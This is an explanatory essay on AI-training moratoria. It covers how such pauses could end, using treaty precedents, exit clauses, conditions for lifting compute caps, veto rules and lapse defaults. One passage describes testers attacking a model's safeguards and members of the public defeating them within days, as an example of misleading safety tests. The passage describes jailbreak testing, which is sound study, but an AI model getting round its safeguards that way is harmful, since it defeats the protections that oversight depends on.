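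The table is not a sound basis for estimating the probability that a halt will last. Five of the eight halts lasted or became bans, but even if they were a random sample, the true share could be anywhere from about 24% to 91%. The sample is not random, because lasting bans are better remembered than brief pauses, which probably makes halts seem to last more often than they do. Anyone can also change the count by adding a favourite example. The cases overlap too, since two concern the same research, and cloning and genome editing have many of the same opponents. Not every lasting ban is a mistake or permanent, and whaling, for example, could resume next year if enough governments changed their minds.

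The cases show that official end dates are poor predictions of when a moratorium will end. This matters most to people who think the danger from AI is moderate, because at a 20% risk of catastrophe, even a small chance that a pause never ends can outweigh its benefits.

### Keeping the ability to resume

A government may decide to lift a halt and find that nobody can restart the work, as Germany nearly did in 2022. For AI, expertise is probably harder to preserve than the machines. If a tenth of the engineers who know how to run very large training jobs left the field each year and nobody replaced them, 59% would remain after five years and 12% after twenty. Written instructions would help, but much of the skill is in handling failures across tens of thousands of chips, and people lose that skill without practice.

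As Kawaoka's group shows, one way to keep such skills is to allow work close to the forbidden kind. AI engineers could train models below the compute cap, or occasionally retrain an old model at full scale while inspectors watched. Scher and colleagues would allow some smaller training runs but ban much of the research that keeps experts up to date. This ban would make the halt more secure but the eventual restart slower.

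Chips wear out and become obsolete within several years, so a long halt needs a steady supply of new ones. Companies would pay for these if they could still sell access to existing models, and those sales would also keep data centres running and technicians employed. A moratorium that also stopped companies from deploying their models, as more than 60 organisations demanded in September 2026, would remove most of that income. Governments would then have to pay for the upkeep or accept a much slower restart.

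Safety research has to continue during a halt because, without it, a government would have no better evidence at the end than at the beginning, and would have good grounds for extending the halt. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* describes a long moratorium that ends once humanity has "justified confidence" that advanced AI will not cause a catastrophe. People could use some narrow systems throughout, for example in medicine, and the list of permitted work would grow as researchers understood AI better. The paper suggests that an international project might eventually develop advanced AI slowly and cautiously.

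Expanding the permitted work in steps would also help with Bostrom's reluctant swimmer, since the risk would not all fall on a single day. Under the NIH guidelines for recombinant DNA, researchers gained experience with the safer experiments first, and the NIH relaxed the rules in small steps. This approach works only where a small step can reveal a danger before it becomes a catastrophe. That may be true of models somewhat better than today's, but it is doubtful for the last step to superintelligence.

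Anything that makes it easier to resume a paused activity also makes it easier to cheat on the pause. Japan's research fleet kept the country's whaling industry alive, and critics said that was the fleet's purpose. A country with experienced engineers, modern chips and regular practice at large training runs could break an AI agreement quickly. But in Gan's model, a leader who can restart promptly is better able to deter cheating. An international project could ease this trade-off by employing many of the engineers and keeping the largest clusters under joint guard, which would preserve the skills without letting any one government use them alone.

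## How an agreement could provide for its own end

Governments that sign a pause have to decide how it could end before they know what they will want when that time comes. If ending it is too easy, the first government to lose patience can end it before it has achieved anything, but if ending it is too hard, the pause may outlast its purpose.

*Terminating Treaties* (Helfer 2012) compares an exit clause to an insurance policy. Countries join more readily, and accept stricter limits, if they can leave an agreement that turns out badly. But a country that expects its partners to leave has less reason to comply. If the clause makes leaving very hard, some countries may refuse to sign and others may stay in and cheat. The Paris climate agreement requires only a year's notice after the first three years, and the United States has left it twice. An exit clause doesn't guarantee honesty, though.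 No country has ever used the one in the Biological Weapons Convention, yet Boris Yeltsin admitted as president of Russia that there had been a violation.

One country leaving is also different from all of them agreeing to lift the limits once the danger has passed. Supporters of a conditional halt hope for such a joint decision, but earlier treaties offer little guidance on it.

### What earlier treaties provide

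Finke surveyed nine treaties on weapons and the environment. None of them names criteria on which the whole treaty lapses because it has achieved its aim. They mainly regulate how a country may leave while the problem remains. Three of them handle this quite differently:

| Treaty | Planned duration | How one country could get out | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| START, 1991, on US and Soviet nuclear arsenals | 15 years, with five-year extensions if both agreed | Six months' notice, with a statement of the "extraordinary events" behind it | Expired in 2009 |
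| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, 1972, on US and Soviet missile defences | Unlimited | Six months' notice, on the same grounds | The United States left in 2002, which ended it |
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922, on the warships of five powers | At least until the end of 1936 | Two years' notice, which ended the treaty for everyone | Japan gave notice in 1934, and it ended in 1936 |

Under START, the limits would continue only if the two countries agreed to extend them. Its successor, New START, had a ten-year term and allowed one extension of up to five years. The countries used the extension, but Russia suspended its participation before the treaty expired in 2026.

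The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty had no end date, but it was easy to leave. A government could withdraw if it decided that extraordinary events had jeopardised its supreme interests, and Helfer points out that such clauses generally let the departing country judge that for itself. When President George W. Bush withdrew the United States, he said the treaty hindered the development of defences against terrorists and rogue states. An AI agreement with the same clause would let a government leave whenever it found a rival's progress alarming enough.

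The Washington Naval Treaty most closely resembles a compute cap because it set numerical limits on ships not yet built. Members could suspend it in wartime, but in peacetime none could leave before the end of 1936. They also promised to meet after eight years to consider new technology. Japan disliked the ratios, under which it would eventually have nine modern capital ships and the United States and Britain 15 each. Its ambassador's note, *The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State*, called it "inadmissible" to let the treaty continue. The US Department of State (1934) expressed regret but accepted that any nation may decline to renew a treaty. The fixed term kept Japan in the treaty for more than a decade, although Finke notes that several members violated its spirit or its terms. After that, Japan alone was able to end the treaty for all five members.

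### A treaty with no exit clause

Negotiators could also omit an exit clause. Helfer cites a sample of 142 agreements in which more than half of those on security had none. If a treaty has no exit clause, the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* bars a country from withdrawing unless the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies a right to leave. Even then, the country must give twelve months' notice.

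Lawyers disagree about which treaties imply a right to withdraw. In 1963 Humphrey Waldock, who was helping to draft the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, proposed a list of treaties that should continue indefinitely, and he included disarmament treaties. His colleagues could not agree on the list and settled for vaguer wording. A treaty to pause AI training looks a lot like a disarmament treaty, so a government would probably have a weak case for an implied right to leave it.

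In 1997, North Korea tried to leave a UN human rights covenant that has no exit clause. The UN Secretary-General took the view that every other member would have to consent. North Korea seems to have accepted this, and in 2000 it submitted a long overdue report. By contrast, in 2003 it announced its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which has an exit clause, and it later tested nuclear weapons. Submitting a report is a much smaller concession than giving up nuclear weapons, so the two cases are weak evidence that leaving out an exit clause works better.

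A country can also appeal to a fundamental change of circumstances. Finke suggests that one likely case is a country outside the agreement gaining a realistic chance of overtaking its members. However, the rule covers only changes that the parties did not foresee, and people discussing a pause have foreseen this one for years. A breakthrough in safety research would also have been foreseen, since the parties would have signed in the hope of one. So in practice, a pause with no exit clause would end lawfully only if every member agreed, and a country that expected to lose the race afterwards might never agree.

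### Conditions for relaxing the limits

Finke judges possible conditions for relaxing an agreement on four qualities. An accurate condition follows the real level of risk, even when people try to manipulate it. A verifiable one leaves no doubt about whether the parties have met it. A condition should also preserve sovereignty, meaning each country's freedom to act if its view of AI changes, and ideally have a precedent in earlier treaties. He assumes that the signatories fear AI about as much as governments feared nuclear war in the 1960s, and so ranks accuracy first, then sovereignty, verifiability and precedent.

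| Condition for relaxing the limits | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| A fixed date | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A global AI project exists | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
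| Parties specify conditions later | Not rated | Not rated | High | Medium |

An agreement could end on a fixed date, which anyone can check, but the date would have no connection with the risk. Companies that expected the limits to expire could spend the last years preparing enormous training runs. They and their opponents would also know when to lobby governments about renewal. If the agreement sets no condition for ending, companies have no deadline to prepare for, but any single government can keep the limits in place by refusing to consent to their removal.

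A government that wants to leave the agreement can describe almost anything as an extraordinary event. Other governments can refuse to recognise its withdrawal, as many have with North Korea's withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but this may not stop it from building what it wants.

The absence of incidents would be a weak sign of safety, partly because people can deliberately cause or hide them. One database that Finke cites counted 370 AI-related incidents in 2025 and attributed 211 of them to malicious actors. Someone who wanted to keep the limits could stage an incident, and a company that wanted to lift them could conceal one or blame the user. Even if the record were accurate, years without accidents under a cap would show only that people can live safely with the permitted models, but the decision is whether to allow stronger ones.

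An agreement could allow its limits to be lifted once an international AI project exists, which is easy to check. A single project would end the race between companies, so its managers could spend longer on safety, but they would still have to decide when to go further. Governments eager to lift the limits could set up a project in name only. If the limits could be lifted only once a particular country took part, that country could keep them in place by staying out.

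Progress in preparedness comes closest to what people care about. Finke uses the term for safety research together with society's ability to cope with cyberattacks, unemployment and other effects of AI. It is hard to decide who should judge this progress. A council of experts could estimate the chance of human extinction over, say, 25 years, with and without the agreement. But governments might be more or less cautious than the council, or care more about unemployment, and would not like to be bound by its answer. They would also fight over its membership, because whoever chose the experts could influence the result. The 2025 Statement on Superintelligence sets conditions of scientific consensus and public support, but does not say who would judge whether they had been met.

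Alternatively, the council could judge solutions to specific problems, as mathematicians do for the Millennium Prize Problems. It might ask for a mathematical proof that a capable system meets its safety requirements, an explanation of the system's outputs that people can understand, or a system that nobody can trick into giving harmful answers.

Finke's example of the last kind shows how a test can mislead. Paid testers spent 3,000 hours attacking a model's safeguards, and none of them got harmful answers to all ten forbidden questions. In a separate challenge that the developers opened to the public, several people beat every level within five days. A company that wanted the limits lifted would prefer the first test, while someone who wanted them kept could insist that no attack ever succeed, a standard that perhaps no system will meet.

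### Five years to agree on the conditions

Nobody can yet write a good condition for relaxing the limits, so Finke would have governments start the limits now and specify the conditions later, after further research. He adapts the idea from the protection of the ozone layer. In 1985 governments committed to little more than research, and two years later they agreed on binding limits in the Montreal Protocol. Finke reverses that order because AI moves too fast for it.

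Finke recommends a five-year agreement. During that time, a new organisation proposes conditions for relaxing it, which must cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic effects on society. The parties must approve these conditions, which protects governments from any they consider too lax or too strict. If the parties cannot agree by the end of the five years, they may extend the agreement by two years or terminate it. Finke also mentions that approval from certain countries, named in advance, could be enough.

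A country could leave earlier because of extraordinary events, on four months' notice, which is shorter than in most treaties. Finke imagines a country outside the agreement that has acquired enough chips for a training run at the limit and is starting to build a data centre for them. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took around four months, so members would have time to respond before the new one was ready. He would leave out the withdrawal clause if every country capable of frontier training had signed.

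The short notice period helps members against an outsider but protects them less from each other. The time members have to respond shrinks as a pause goes on, so by the fifth year the notice could be most of the warning they get.

Scher and colleagues would make leaving much harder, with the same withdrawal terms as Yudkowsky and Soares's treaty. Twelve months' notice makes sense in their plan because they expect the coalition to stop outsiders, by force if necessary, whereas Finke assumes that members may have to compete with outsiders.

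They also want more before the limits end. The conditions they suggest are:

- a strong field of alignment research that has been solving problems successfully for years;
- an established consensus that methods for aligning superintelligence work;
- strong controls on misuse and on the spread of dangerous AI;
- a cautious AI project under global monitoring.

World leaders might add others, such as a solution to mass unemployment. Each condition is reasonable, but a long list is hard to complete. If each of the four had a 70% chance of being met within twenty years, and the chances were independent, there would be only a 24% chance of meeting all four. Progress on one would probably help with the others, so the true chance might be between 24% and 70%.

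These conditions appear in the discussion of the plan, but the draft's article on duration omits them and makes the agreement's duration unlimited. Scher and colleagues say the details are open to debate, and they recognise that leaders might abandon the agreement for a worse reason, such as fear that a secret project was about to succeed. A list of conditions would not prevent that, but it would make it harder for a government to pretend that safety had been the reason.

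### Raising a compute cap in steps

A compute cap can end in stages. Suppose governments start with the draft agreement's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP and plan six increases of about 3.2 times each, to reach 10^27. They consider one increase a year. At the recent growth rate of 4.5-fold a year, each increase equals about nine months of growth in compute.

Scher and colleagues describe most of the procedures an agreement would need to provide for its own end. A technical body tests models trained under the cap and can propose changes to the cap. An Executive Council, at first only the United States and China, supervises the body, and either country can veto its decisions. In an emergency, the body's Director-General can change the cap immediately, but only for thirty days.

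| Decision | Who decides | If the two governments disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the cap from 10^24 to 3.2 × 10^24 | The technical body proposes it, and both governments must accept | The cap stays at 10^24 |
| Cut it back to 10^24 after a model fails a test | The Director-General, at once | The cut lasts thirty days |
| Keep the cut after thirty days | Both governments | The cap returns to 3.2 × 10^24 |
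| Abolish the cap after the sixth step | Both governments, by amending the agreement | The cap stays at 10^27 |

The third row shows a weakness in the draft. A veto usually keeps the lower limit in place, but after an emergency cut it brings back the higher one, so a single government could reopen training that had just gone wrong. It would be safer to keep the cut until both governments agreed to undo it. The risk would then be an overcautious Director-General, whom the Council could dismiss only if both governments agreed. In either case, the model that failed its test would still exist, and inspectors would have to secure its weights.

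The number of countries with a veto also matters. Suppose each has an 80% chance of approving a step that is really safe and a 20% chance of approving one that is really dangerous, and that they judge independently:

| Rule for each yearly vote | Chance that a safe step goes ahead | Chance that a dangerous step goes ahead | Average time for six safe steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both of two countries must agree | 64% | 4% | 9.4 years |
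| All five of five countries must agree | 33% | 0.03% | 18 years |
| The step goes ahead unless both of two object | 96% | 36% | 6.3 years |
| The step goes ahead unless all five of five object | Almost 100% | 67% | 6 years |

Adding three countries to the Council would double the length of the halt even if AI were safe throughout. This supports Scher and colleagues' decision to give few countries a veto, though the rest of the world may not like it. Repeated votes are also a risk, because a dangerous step put to a vote every year for ten years would have a one-in-three chance of passing, even if both countries had to agree. The technical body should therefore need new evidence before proposing a rejected step again.

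### What happens when nobody agrees

The last table compares two defaults for what happens if governments cannot reach a decision. If the limits continue, people who want to lift them have to show that doing so is safe, and if the limits lapse, people who want to keep them have to show that training is still dangerous. The evidence will probably be unclear, and then the side that has to prove its point is likely to lose.

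Finke's agreement seems to lapse by default, because the parties have to agree on an extension. A government that wanted to resume training could reject every proposed condition for five years, refuse the extension, and then be free to resume, so it would have little reason to negotiate seriously. Under the draft of Scher and colleagues, the limits continue by default, so a government that wants to keep them has little reason to negotiate. The higher people think the risk of catastrophe is, the more reason they have to want the limits to continue by default.

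A lapse clause doesn't guarantee that an agreement will end. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970 for an initial 25 years, and in 1995 its members extended it indefinitely. The extension was easier because most members had no nuclear weapons and wanted the limits to last. Countries with large AI industries might not want limits on training to last.

Technology can also change the default. Scher and colleagues mention chips with built-in locks that stop working unless several countries keep renewing their permission. If one country left the agreement, its chips would shut down unless the others kept renewing theirs. This would make a lapse much less dangerous, but it would also let any country whose permission was required threaten to shut down the others' data centres.

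Under a compute cap, AI capability can keep rising even if governments deadlock. If better algorithms keep cutting the compute needed for a given capability by two-thirds a year, a cap stuck at 10^24 FLOP would loosen by almost one of the six steps each year. To hold capability steady, governments would have to keep lowering the cap, and both would have to approve each reduction. The restrictions on research are meant to prevent this loosening, but if they failed, six years of deadlock would allow nearly as much progress as six approved increases, without anyone having agreed that any of it was safe.
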